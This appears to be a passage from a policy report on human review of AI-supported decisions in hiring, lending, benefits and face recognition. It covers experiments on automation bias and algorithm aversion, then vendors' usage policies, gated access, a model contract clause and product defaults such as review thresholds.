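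For well-paid jobs, participants with no AI chose a mostly White shortlist 49 percent of the time. They did so 90 percent of the time when the AI recommended only White applicants, and 9 percent of the time when it recommended only non-White applicants. The researchers also tested a milder bias that they had measured in real language models. In that test, the AI favoured White applicants about 74 percent of the time, and participants did so 75 percent of the time. Even participants who rated the advice as poor often followed it. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for well-paid jobs, they chose mostly White shortlists less often, by about 45 percentage points.

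None of these shortlists was a mistake by itself, because the applicants were equally good. A manager who checked them one at a time would have found suitable people on every list and nothing to correct.

### Overriding right outputs

People also reject good advice. One of the figures in the emissions experiment was correct, but only 21 percent of participants accepted it. To see why it was correct, they had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways.

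*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found much wider distrust among professionals. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

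About a third of the professionals decided without a tool. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which tool they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Most participants would have earned more by always following either tool. Even when a tool graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. They earned no more with a tool than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow the tools *algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias.

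The professionals followed the discriminatory tool as readily as the fair one despite the warning, so their distrust didn't protect applicants from discrimination. Those who decided without a tool favoured women over comparable men. This preference disappeared with the fair tool. With the discriminatory tool, professionals favoured men over comparable women, and Germans over Italians.

The Commission's two summaries of the experiment are both fair, though they seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone could not prevent discrimination. Advice that changes only a few decisions will still skew the overall result if it always pushes in the same direction.

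It is unclear why the American participants followed the AI so closely and the European professionals hardly at all. The Americans had little time and were choosing among equals, so a recommendation could break a tie. The professionals had their own views on what mattered and were comparing people who differed in age, education and income. A vendor therefore can't assume that its customers' reviewers will trust the AI too much. If they already ignore good advice, training that warns them about automation bias could lead them to ignore more of it.

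### Selective adherence

Human review would be a poor safeguard against discrimination if reviewers followed a tool mainly when it agreed with their prejudices, because they would accept a biased tool's recommendations and reject a fair tool's corrections. Some earlier research points this way. A 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, found that frontline officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. But that judgment may be sound, so the finding is not quite evidence of prejudice.

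In the Commission's experiment, the researchers concluded that professionals overrode the fair tool to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the discriminatory tool more when it shared their preferences. Their data support a weaker claim. Professionals who said beforehand that they preferred men did choose men more often, but the effect of such preferences was about the same with the fair tool, the discriminatory tool and no tool at all. If the professionals had been following the tools selectively, their preferences should have mattered more when a tool agreed with them.

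The American hiring experiment doesn't show selective adherence either. For well-paid jobs, a strong bias towards White applicants shifted participants' choices by 41 percentage points, and an equally strong bias against them by 40. Neither the participants' stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations helped predict their choices.

Selective adherence therefore has weaker support in these two experiments than the other failures, though the experiments may understate it. The European professionals had just stated their preferences and read a description of how their tool treated gender and nationality, which could have made them more careful. Pressures at work may also differ. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, the researchers found that people saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness.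 They also said they lacked guidance on when to override a tool and seldom learned how their decisions turned out. If an employer has a fixed idea of who "fits", such a reviewer has little reason to question a tool whose recommendations match it.

### Showing reviewers the tool's bias

One remedy is to tell reviewers, case by case, how biased the tool is. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 non-expert Americans, who decided whether to grant parole. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The criminal histories came from real US records, but the researchers altered the profiles so that each history appeared equally often for Black and White people and for men and women. The recommendations were artificial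 and right half the time, and the bias in the charts came from random numbers.

Participants were right about 60 percent of the time in all three conditions, but the gap between each person's accuracy on Black and on White candidates shrank. It averaged 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. The gap between men and women shrank similarly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

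The different numbers of cases make this doubtful. An unbiased person will still do better on one group than on the other by luck, especially over a few cases. If that person is right 60 percent of the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The participants' gaps were about that size or smaller. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the design would not distort their results, but by these figures, little of the difference can be credited to the charts. Many participants also misread the charts, correctly identifying the amount of bias 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time. A trial with equal numbers of cases in each condition could show whether such warnings work.

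### Whether to remove the person

A customer might do better without human reviewers if they miss many errors and add some of their own. The best-known evidence for this is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

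In one of the tasks, spotting fake reviews, the software alone was right 73 percent of the time, according to Clark (2024) in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*. People alone were right 55 percent of the time, and people with the software 69 percent, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). At those rates, the software would make 270 mistakes in 1,000 reviews by itself and 310 with a person in charge of it.

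Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and there were signs that the problem might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss when the researchers analysed them separately. But when the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they found the loss again. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers published up to October 2026. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. That shortfall had been 0.23 in 2024.

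The newer figures call for some caution. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI by itself, so the rest can't show whether the person added anything to what the AI could do alone.

There is a good case for removing the human reviewer when the software is clearly more accurate, the file contains everything relevant and a mistake does little harm. Filtering fake reviews on a website meets all three conditions, but decisions about loans, jobs and benefits usually don't.

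In the Commission's experiment, for instance, the professionals were given the same facts about each applicant as the software, so they had little to add. On the job, a loan officer can find out more. HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society, gives the examples of an applicant whose income has changed because of parental benefits and one who owns property that could serve as security. An experiment that fixes the information in advance cannot measure how much a reviewer gains by calling the applicant.

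The more accurate tool may also be the more discriminatory one. In the Commission's banking scenario, the tool that used gender and nationality was right 91.7 percent of the time, and the fair tool 84.5 percent. The researchers didn't test either tool on fresh data, so both figures may be too high. A rule that removed people wherever the software was more accurate than they were could leave these decisions to a tool that EU law might well prohibit.

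A customer also has options between having a person approve everything and having no person at all. The 2024 review found that where people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both. In the 2026 update, results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this is only a correlation. A lender might let its software approve the clear cases and have loan officers decide those that depend on facts outside the file.

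### What average accuracy hides

Four in every seven figures in the emissions experiment were wrong. When errors are rarer, a reviewer can have high average accuracy without catching any of them. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 people and is wrong about 30 of them. An officer who confirms every refusal is right 97 percent of the time but catches no errors. A more suspicious colleague catches 24 of the 30 errors but also reverses 194 of the 970 correct refusals, so she is right only 80 percent of the time. To compare the two, the bank needs to know how many wrong refusals each catches, how many correct ones each reverses, and how much each kind of mistake costs.

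An average error rate also doesn't show who bears the errors. The software's 30 mistakes might fall on 30 unrelated people, or on all 30 applicants whose income comes from abroad. It is 97 percent accurate either way, but in the second case it is wrong about everyone in that group. An officer who sees one of these files a week may take each for an odd case. If other banks use the same software, the applicant will face the same mistake at each one, whereas loan officers who decided for themselves would at least make different mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's errors followed a pattern when they were correcting a machine's suggestions and were more random in purely human work.

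The same researchers note that studies that judge quality by how often reviewers agree may overestimate it, because the same suggestion can influence all the reviewers.

Any accuracy figure also depends on which answers the researchers treat as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people classified medical images with and without AI. Measured against the original labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4 percent without AI to 65.3 percent with it. When the researchers used independent radiologists' answers instead and dropped the ambiguous images, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, about half the original gain. The study gives a baseline of 77.8 percent for the remaining images, apparently the score for giving every image the more common label, and accuracy was not much higher than that with or without AI.

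Most medical images have a right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses fairness in hiring, which is harder to judge because the customer's reviewer may not share the vendor's idea of what is fair. If a manager thinks the tool undervalues career breaks and so interviews a woman it ranked low, the vendor might call that an error while the manager calls it a correction. The customer has to decide what is fair before anyone can count the reviewer's mistakes.

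### From the laboratory to the office

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent an hour or less on a task with no consequences for anyone. A trained underwriter might catch far more conceptual errors than people who had just learned what "Scope 2 emissions" are, but she might also catch fewer errors of every kind by the end of a long week. The Commission used professionals, but their tasks differed from their usual work. Those in human resources predicted how well strangers would do at arithmetic, and those in banking predicted how much strangers would repay in a game. None could interview anyone.

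Short experiments mainly capture people's first reactions to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people change with continued use. Some users become complacent, some start to ignore the tool's warnings, and others learn when to trust it. A catch rate from a half-hour session might therefore be too high or too low for a reviewer who has used the tool for a year. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the assistance at different times for different people. Researchers could then separate the effect of first seeing the tool from the effect of getting used to it, and could check whether people had lost skill after it was removed.

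The emissions, hiring and parole experiments also used simulated AI advice, and the Commission's tools were small statistical models built from data on 528 people. Current language models probably make fewer mistakes than the AI in these studies, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to see. If half of a model's errors were spelling errors and half were conceptual, reviewers would catch about 56 percent of them at the rates found in the emissions experiment. If a better model made fewer errors but nine in ten were conceptual, reviewers would catch about 36 percent. Fewer errors would get through if the total fell by more than about a third, even though each reviewer would look less effective.

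### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who researches technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that the policies expect people to notice and correct an algorithm when it is wrong or unfair, which people cannot reliably do.

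His second step is to argue that such policies make it easier to adopt tools that nobody should be using. An agency that wants to use a doubtful tool can reassure legislators and the public by promising that an official will check its outputs. The tool then goes into use with its flaws uncorrected. When it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

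Green would shift the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify giving it any role in the decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it. For a benefits agency, this would mean testing caseworkers on realistic files before launch. If they caught only a third of the serious errors, the agency could not list their review as a safeguard.

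The newer experiments support part of Green's argument. People followed biased advice even when they had a poor opinion of it or had been explicitly warned, and a bonus for accuracy made no difference. But he shows only that human review is a weak defence against a bad tool, and officials may do worse without the tool. In both large reviews, people with AI did better than people alone. An agency that rejected a tool because its caseworkers missed half of the tool's errors could end up with more wrong decisions, so its evidence should include how well they do without the tool.

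#### Dignity, contestability and responsibility

Some defenders of human review say it has purposes besides catching errors. Wilson and colleagues cite Reuben Binns, who says a person can adapt to circumstances, answer for the decision, and give reasons that someone else can challenge. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, says that involving people is a normative and political choice, which a society might keep making even if machines could oversee themselves. A woman who loses her disability benefit may reasonably want a person to have considered her situation, even if the software would have reached the same result.

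This is a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't excuse review in name only. A doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds has not considered the patient and cannot give reasons of his own. Dignity and contestability may also be easier to secure in an appeal, where the affected person can speak and the reviewer has to reply. Customers should therefore decide what they want review to achieve. If they present it as a check on errors, they should provide the kind of evidence Green asks for. If its purpose is to make someone answerable, they should show that the reviewer can explain the result and change it.

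#### Whether better design can fix it

The other main reply is that reviewers fail because organisations give them badly designed work. The EDPS (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, agrees with Green that many common assumptions about human monitors are too optimistic, but it recommends practical measures vendors and customers can take to make oversight work.

So far, experiments give this view only modest support. In the American hiring study, participants who took an unconscious bias test beforehand chose applicants who defied racial stereotypes up to 13 percent more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The 2026 review of generative AI found that people gained more from AI that explained its output. This is also a correlation, and it measures improvement over people's unaided work, not how many of the AI's errors they catch.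 In other trials, some interface techniques have reduced over-reliance.

The emissions experiment suggests why design may matter more than effort or pay. People caught most of the errors they could find by comparing two things on the screen, but missed most of those that required them to apply a rule they had just learned. A customer can therefore show the source document beside each output and give the conceptual questions to people who know the subject. It would still have to test those reviewers on its own cases, since a bank cannot predict how many wrongful refusals its officers will catch from how well members of the public read emissions tables.

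## Writing the requirement into contracts and access rules

Testing reviewers and giving them enough time costs a customer money that its competitors may not be spending. If the law doesn't require these measures, the vendor can try to require them by contract. Vendors mostly rely on a *usage policy*, a set of contractual rules on what customers may do with the product. A vendor can also refuse to supply a product until it has approved the customer's planned use.

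### How a usage policy binds

A usage policy has legal force because the customer accepts it as part of a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include its usage policy, and developers who build apps for ChatGPT accept terms that "incorporate by reference" OpenAI's usage policies. Microsoft makes customers responsible for following the latest version of its rules, so their duties can change during a contract.

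There are often several companies between the vendor and the person who reads the output. Suppose an HR software company buys access to Anthropic's model Claude through a cloud provider, builds a candidate-ranking tool on it and sells the tool to a retailer. Anthropic's usage policy applies to all of them, and to the retailer's recruiters. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the policy still applies when a company buys access through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and that a company cannot excuse a breach by saying that its agent acted on its own initiative.

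But the recruiters may never have seen Anthropic's policy. In practice, each company has to pass the terms on to the next. For example, Databricks, a data software company, keeps a copy of OpenAI's policies in its own documentation. The law firm Marks & Clerk warns in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a business offering a chatbot built on Claude may be exposed by what its users do, and advises checking that the business's own terms cover this. If the HR company passes nothing on, Anthropic may struggle to enforce the policy against the retailer. Anthropic can cut off the HR company, but that would also take the tool away from employers that review every candidate properly.

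The usual sanction is loss of access. Anthropic may warn a customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access. OpenAI lets customers appeal, while Microsoft can withdraw a service at its "sole discretion". Google combines automated systems with human review to find violations.

Anthropic recently changed its policy so that it can act when it suspects a violation, not only when it learns of one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). This could help enforce human review, because a vendor can rarely prove that nobody is reading the outputs. Ten thousand job rejections sent in one night would justify suspicion, though a recruiter might have approved them earlier. Rijo adds that warning and limiting customers are new options. A vendor may be more willing to use them than to terminate a large customer, which would lose it revenue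 and might leave a benefits office unable to process claims.

The people affected by a decision usually can't enforce any of these terms. A rejected applicant is not a party to the contract between Anthropic and the HR company, and in general only the parties to a contract can enforce it. UnitedHealth's patients could sue for breach of contract because the insurer had described its review process in documents it gave them. English law lets the parties give an outsider the right to enforce their contract, so a vendor could offer affected people that right, but customers would probably resist a term that let applicants sue them.

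### From approval to self-assessment

OpenAI began with much closer control. According to the changelog in its policies, it added detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and later reviewed developers' applications before they went live. On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, provided they submitted their applications and complied with its policies. On 9 November it ended registration and said it would instead monitor for violations using automated and manual methods.

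The change moved the first judgment about compliance from the vendor to the customer. During app review, a company that wanted to screen tenants had to show OpenAI its plans, and OpenAI could ask who would check the results. After November 2022, such a company read the rules and decided for itself whether it complied. Monitoring might reveal that it was scoring tenants, but not whether a landlord read their applications before refusing them. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in its changelog. It released ChatGPT three weeks later, and it would have needed a very large staff to review every application developers later built.

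### From bans to conditional permission

In March 2023 Google barred automated decisions in areas that affect people's rights or well-being, such as finance, employment and housing. The ban did not mention human supervision. Google listed it under content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so a lender with honest intentions could have argued that the ban didn't apply to it.

On 17 December 2024 Google moved the rule to its section on dangerous and illegal activities and rewrote it. The ban now covers only decisions made without human supervision that have a material detrimental impact on individual rights. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the update as simpler language, with no new policies and no change in enforcement. If Google had always allowed supervised decisions, customers who took the 2023 text literally had been giving up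 permitted uses. The new wording clearly allows those uses but leaves customers to arrange the supervision, which Google does not define.

OpenAI seems to have made a similar change. It prohibited automated high-risk decisions entirely at the time of Google's update, according to Best of AI's *Google says customers can use its AI in 'high-risk' domains* (2024), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report. By November 2025, OpenAI prohibited them only "without human review". In a June 2026 statement that Amnesty International reproduced, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions without appropriate review. That is consistent with the earlier ban, which covered all such decisions, reviewed or not.

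Microsoft adopted a similar rule after promising in 2018 only to "encourage and help" customers to keep control. Its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, issued in February 2025 and revised that April, prohibits customers from making decisions or taking actions "without appropriate human oversight" in applications that may have a consequential impact on someone. The duty now falls on the customer, and Microsoft can withdraw the service if the customer ignores it. But customers still have to work out what "appropriate" means, as they did under the 2018 principle, which used the same word.

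### Whose decisions count

Anthropic has allowed high-risk uses with human review since 2024, but it has changed which outputs need review. According to its *Updating our Usage Policy*, the requirement first applied to organisations whose products affect matters such as healthcare decisions and legal guidance. Anthropic's June 2024 policy required a qualified professional to review advice for consumers and "decisions made about an individual".

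Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed this from 15 September 2025, applying the requirements only to "consumer-facing" outputs and not to those between businesses. The policy's own wording was less clear. The clause, as copied on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, covers "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers". A tool that ranks job applicants shows its results to recruiters, so the HR company selling it could treat this as one business serving another, but an applicant ranked last could reply that it affected her directly. The update gave vendors of such tools an argument for doing without review, even though their outputs could decide who got an interview.

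The current policy removes that argument because it covers recommendations in the listed areas regardless of who sees them first. Anthropic published it on 8 October 2026, and the policy page gives 12 November 2026 as its effective date. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifying existing rules, and Cornelißen reports that, by the company's account, the high-risk duties have not changed. But for an HR company that had relied on the 2025 announcement, the clarification works much like a new duty. Cornelißen also observes that once a duty is explicit, a software company's customers or its own legal department can hold the company to it.

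Anthropic also changed who is responsible for the information and who must be told about the AI. The 2024 clause made "your business" responsible for the information's accuracy and appropriateness. The 2026 clause makes the qualified person responsible instead, although the customer must still implement the controls and can still lose access. In 2024 the customer had to tell its "customers or end users" about the AI, which for a ranking tool could mean the recruiters. The customer must now tell the person the decision is about.

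### From decisions to actions

AI agents have made the word "decision" less useful in contracts and access rules. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to handle its post. The agent finds that a claimant has not sent a bank statement, marks her claim incomplete and closes the file. Nobody decided to refuse her, and the office might say it had only automated its paperwork.

From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's rule covers high-stakes "actions" as well as "decisions", so closing the file would need human review. The customer therefore has to check everything its agent can do for steps that could harm someone, when before it could check only for formal decisions.

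Microsoft added duties for autonomous systems in its April 2025 revision. They apply to a customer that builds a system able to decide and act with little or no human intervention. The customer must:

- make sure that the system complies with the whole code
- give people controls to monitor its actions, detect anomalies and intervene when appropriate, especially where an action is sensitive or irreversible and could cause harm
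- put in place controls that warn of failures and correct them, as appropriate
- document what the system can do by itself, its limitations, and how it makes decisions and takes actions

These duties apply to the customer as a designer as well as a user. That makes sense when the customer has chosen which records the agent can open and which buttons it can press, since Microsoft may know neither. The duties are more permissive than OpenAI's rule in one respect. A person who watches the benefits agent and can reopen files might satisfy the duty to monitor and intervene, but OpenAI requires human review of the step itself. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under its own code of conduct, so the standard a customer must meet may depend on which company it buys from.

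### Gated access

With *gated access*, a customer needs the vendor's approval before it can use a product. The customer must first explain how it plans to use the product, and the vendor can set conditions when the customer most wants it. Under a usage policy, the vendor has to discover a breach before it can act.

Microsoft introduced its Limited Access policy for face recognition in June 2022. New customers had to apply before they could use the functions that identify or verify people, and existing customers had a year to get approval. Applicants describe their intended use, and Microsoft opens the service for that use if both the applicant and the use meet its criteria. Functions that only detect a face in a picture stayed open to everyone.

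Microsoft's code bans some uses outright, including face recognition by or for state and local police departments in the United States. Kilmer's department in Florence therefore could not have used Microsoft's service to find Osorio without breaking the code. The code also bans police anywhere from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Police departments can still buy a rival's product, which was one of Microsoft's reasons in 2018 for wanting a law.

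When a vendor approves an application, it knows what the customer intended on the day it applied. Suppose Microsoft approves a football club's plan to check season-ticket holders by their faces and have a steward check the ticket of anyone the system fails to match. A year later, the club dismisses the stewards and turns those people away. Microsoft still receives the same kind of photographs and returns the same kind of scores, so it cannot tell from them that the stewards have gone. If Microsoft required the club to renew its approval every year, it could ask about the stewards, but it would still depend on the club to answer honestly.

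Gating also works better for a narrow product. Face identification has a limited number of uses, so Microsoft can consider each one. A language model has many more, from ranking tenants to drafting newsletters. A vendor could leave general use open and require approval for hiring or lending, but it would then have to find the customers who used the model for these purposes without applying.

Vendors of language models mostly require approval for other risks. Anthropic's policy names two programmes through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, and neither concerns decisions about people. OpenAI requires its approval for national security and law enforcement uses. From November 2026 it will also require approval for companies that give others direct access to its models, but not for those that only build the models into an application.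 A marketplace reselling access to OpenAI's models would therefore need approval, but the HR company with its ranking tool would not. A vendor that wanted to ensure human review in hiring would do better to require approval for the HR company, because one approval could set the conditions for every employer that buys the tool.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The licence can contain the same restrictions as a usage policy. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, forbids fully automated decisions that adversely affect someone's legal rights, and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same restriction. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which governs a set of open medical models, also covers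 models that customers derive from them, and forbids customers from letting others use them for prohibited purposes.

A developer that releases a model for download gives up the ability to withdraw access. If an insurer uses a downloaded Google model to refuse claims without review, Google can tell the insurer that it has broken the licence, but the copy on the insurer's computers will keep working. Google would have to discover the breach, even though the insurer's requests never reach its servers, and then sue. Other developers use ordinary open-source licences, such as the MIT licence, which place no restrictions on use.

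A cloud company that rents out an open model can enforce its own terms and switch the service off. For a customer that runs the model itself, the law is likely to matter more than the licence. Open models also weaken other vendors' approval requirements, because a customer that fails to get approval can download an open model instead if a good enough one exists.

### Rewards for good review

Vendors could also offer commercial incentives for human review. They already attach conditions to some commercial benefits. Thurrott's *Google Will Indemnify Customers for Generative AI Use* describes Google's promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims over its AI, provided that they don't intentionally use it to infringe other people's rights. A vendor could similarly offer to share the cost of a discrimination claim if the customer had reviewed the case properly. It could also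 certify only consultancies that set up proper review for their clients, or charge less for decisions that a person has reviewed.

None of the usage policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft ties an indemnity, a certification or a price to human review. Privately negotiated contracts may, but vendors rarely publish them.

A discount would probably be too small to matter. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on a case, the review costs $5. If the vendor charges 20 cents to process the case, giving the product away would cover only 4 percent of the review's cost. An indemnity is more promising, because a single discrimination suit can cost far more than the software. It would also give the customer a reason to keep good records, since the customer could not claim without them. But the vendor would then have a reason to find fault with the review after the customer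 had been sued, so the contract would have to define proper review precisely.

### A model clause

The vendors' current wording is not very precise. A customer could try to avoid real review by appointing a reviewer with no authority, approving cases in bulk, or calling its decisions recommendations.

| Vendor | Reviewer with no authority | Bulk approval | Decision relabelled as a recommendation |
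|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Prohibited expressly | Prohibited if it is not "meaningful" review | Covered, unless the customer can pass it off as internal analysis |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Covered if it is a step that materially affects someone |
| Google, December 2024 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Probably escapes, because the rule covers only automated decisions |
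| Microsoft, April 2025 | Depends on what oversight is "appropriate" | Depends on what oversight is "appropriate" | Unclear, because the rule covers decisions and actions |

A vendor could use a clause like this instead:

> 1. This clause applies when an output of the Product contributes to refusing, reducing or ending a person's work, credit, insurance, housing, education, care or benefits. An output includes a score, ranking or summary, whatever the Customer calls it. Leaving an application unread because of its rank counts as refusing it.
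> 2. Before the result takes effect, a qualified Reviewer must consider that person's case individually, using relevant records as well as the output, and must record the reasons for the result.
> 3. The Customer must give the Reviewer enough time, and the power to reach a different result without anyone's permission. It must not penalise a Reviewer for disagreeing in good faith.
> 4. The Customer is responsible for compliance. It must impose these terms on anyone to whom it supplies the Product for such uses.
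> 5. If the Customer breaches this clause, the Vendor may suspend these uses without suspending others.

An insurer has a junior clerk review refusals, but she must ask a manager before paying a claim. Paragraph 3 prohibits this because she needs permission to disagree. The insurer could respond by giving her full authority on paper while the manager complains about every claim she pays. The ban on penalties covers those complaints if they affect her pay or prospects, but a contract can do little about complaints that don't. Paragraph 4 makes the insurer responsible, so it cannot defend itself to the vendor by blaming the clerk.

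In bulk approval, a doctor selects 200 denials and signs them together, as former Cigna doctors described. This breaches paragraph 2, which requires individual consideration and reasons. A customer could hide the breach by having the doctor click 200 times and a language model write 200 sets of reasons. The vendor could add a minimum time per case, but five minutes would be too long for a duplicate bill and too short for a cancer patient's file. The clause clearly prohibits this evasion but doesn't help the vendor detect it, so the vendor would still have to look at how the doctors work.

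An employer might relabel the software's rejections as "recommendations" and have an assistant copy them into the hiring system. Paragraph 1 would still apply, because it depends on whether the output contributed to the refusal. The employer could also stop issuing rejections and never read the applications with low scores. The last sentence of paragraph 1 covers that, and customers would find it the hardest part of the clause to accept. An employer with 3,000 applicants would need 150 hours to give each one three minutes. It could reduce this work by not using the software to rank applicants and reading 300 applications chosen at random, which would treat applicants equally but miss most of the best ones. A vendor that finds the clause too strict could let the employer leave low-ranked applications unread if a recruiter reads a random sample of them and the employer widens the search if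 the sample includes good candidates.

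## Building review into the product and its documentation

A contract can require an insurer's doctor to consider each denial individually, but if her screen lists 200 denials above an "approve all" button, she can approve them all without reading any. The company that builds the software can remove the button, change what the doctor sees and decide what she must do before a denial goes out. That company often did not train the model. For example, when an HR software company builds a candidate-ranking tool on Claude, it chooses what recruiters see, and Anthropic can influence those choices only through its terms and documentation.

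### Default settings

A customer that never changes a product's settings uses the vendor's defaults, which may not suit the customer's purpose. For example, Amazon's Rekognition, a service that analyses images, gives each pair of faces it compares a similarity score and drops matches that score below a threshold. The default threshold was 80 percent in July 2018, when the ACLU compared the 535 members of Congress with a database of mugshots and got 28 wrong matches. Amazon replied that 80 percent suited general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99 percent, according to an excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. POGO's *About Face*, by a US group that monitors government, records that an Amazon spokesperson gave a reporter a different recommendation, 95 percent, on the same day.

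Amazon thus recommended one setting to police but shipped a different one as the default, so each department had to find the advice and change the setting itself. Some did not, including a sheriff's office that said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", according to a report quoted in a Canadian parliamentary hearing (openparliament.ca).

Amazon could have sold police a version fixed at 99 percent. That would have protected people from departments that ignored the documentation, but a higher threshold also excludes some correct matches, and a department looking for a lost child may reasonably prefer a longer list. A score of 99 percent also doesn't mean a 99 percent chance that the match is right. If a threshold lets the system wrongly match only one in 100,000 pairs of different people, a search of a million mugshots will still return about ten wrong faces, whether or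 not the culprit is in the database. Amazon therefore also recommended that a person review every match, and AWS's *The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence*, from Amazon's cloud division, advises police to use such technology only to narrow down the possible matches.

AWS was still recommending a 99 percent threshold for law enforcement in late 2025. Amazon had also gone beyond advice by suspending police use of its face recognition for a year in June 2020, then extending the suspension indefinitely in 2021. Rekognition remains on sale. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, AWS closed the streaming video and bulk image features to new customers on 30 April 2026 but did not change the other features.

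In software that recommends decisions about people, a cautious default would hold every adverse outcome until a person acts and let favourable ones through. A customer that wanted automatic refusals would have to switch them on, and the vendor could ask it to name the manager responsible. The vendor of a general-purpose model can't do this easily, because its servers may not be able to tell a refused claim from other text. Any vendor also has to limit how often the default interrupts customers, because they tend to switch off a safeguard that interrupts them constantly, as happened with coding agents.

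### Which cases go to a person

Once a product can hold a case for review, the vendor has to decide which cases to hold. Amazon sold a ready-made service for this, Augmented AI. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* explains that the service sends people a model's low-confidence predictions or a random sample of its predictions. For example, a lender that extracts figures from scanned mortgage applications could have a person check the applications with poor handwriting.

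Routing by confidence works well for that job, because a model's confidence in its reading of a blurred digit is some indication of whether it read the digit correctly. It works less well when the input is clear but wrong. If another customer's missed payments end up in the nurse's credit file, the software will read them perfectly and refuse her loan with high confidence. A confidence score also doesn't measure the stakes. A product that holds everything below 90 percent would have a person check a doubtful photo caption but send an eviction notice at 95 percent without review.

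Augmented AI never offered police much help with face matches. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image* describes the service's built-in workflow as one for moderating unsafe images, so a police department would have had to build its own for faces. A department that isn't already a customer can no longer do this, because AWS closed Augmented AI to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it but won't get new features. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that AWS closed two related services to new customers on the same date, including Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small tasks done by people.

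When the product sends every adverse outcome to a person, review does not depend on the model's confidence, so the reviewer sees the nurse's refusal even if that confidence was high. As in a contract, the rule has to count partial payments and low rankings as adverse outcomes. Reviewers will still not see wrongful approvals, because the rule sends them only adverse outcomes.

A random sample includes confident cases and favourable ones in proportion to their numbers, so the customer can use it to estimate how often the software is wrong overall. But reviewing it corrects only the errors in the sample, and is slow to reveal rare ones. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a sample of 300 has only about a one in four chance of including an example.

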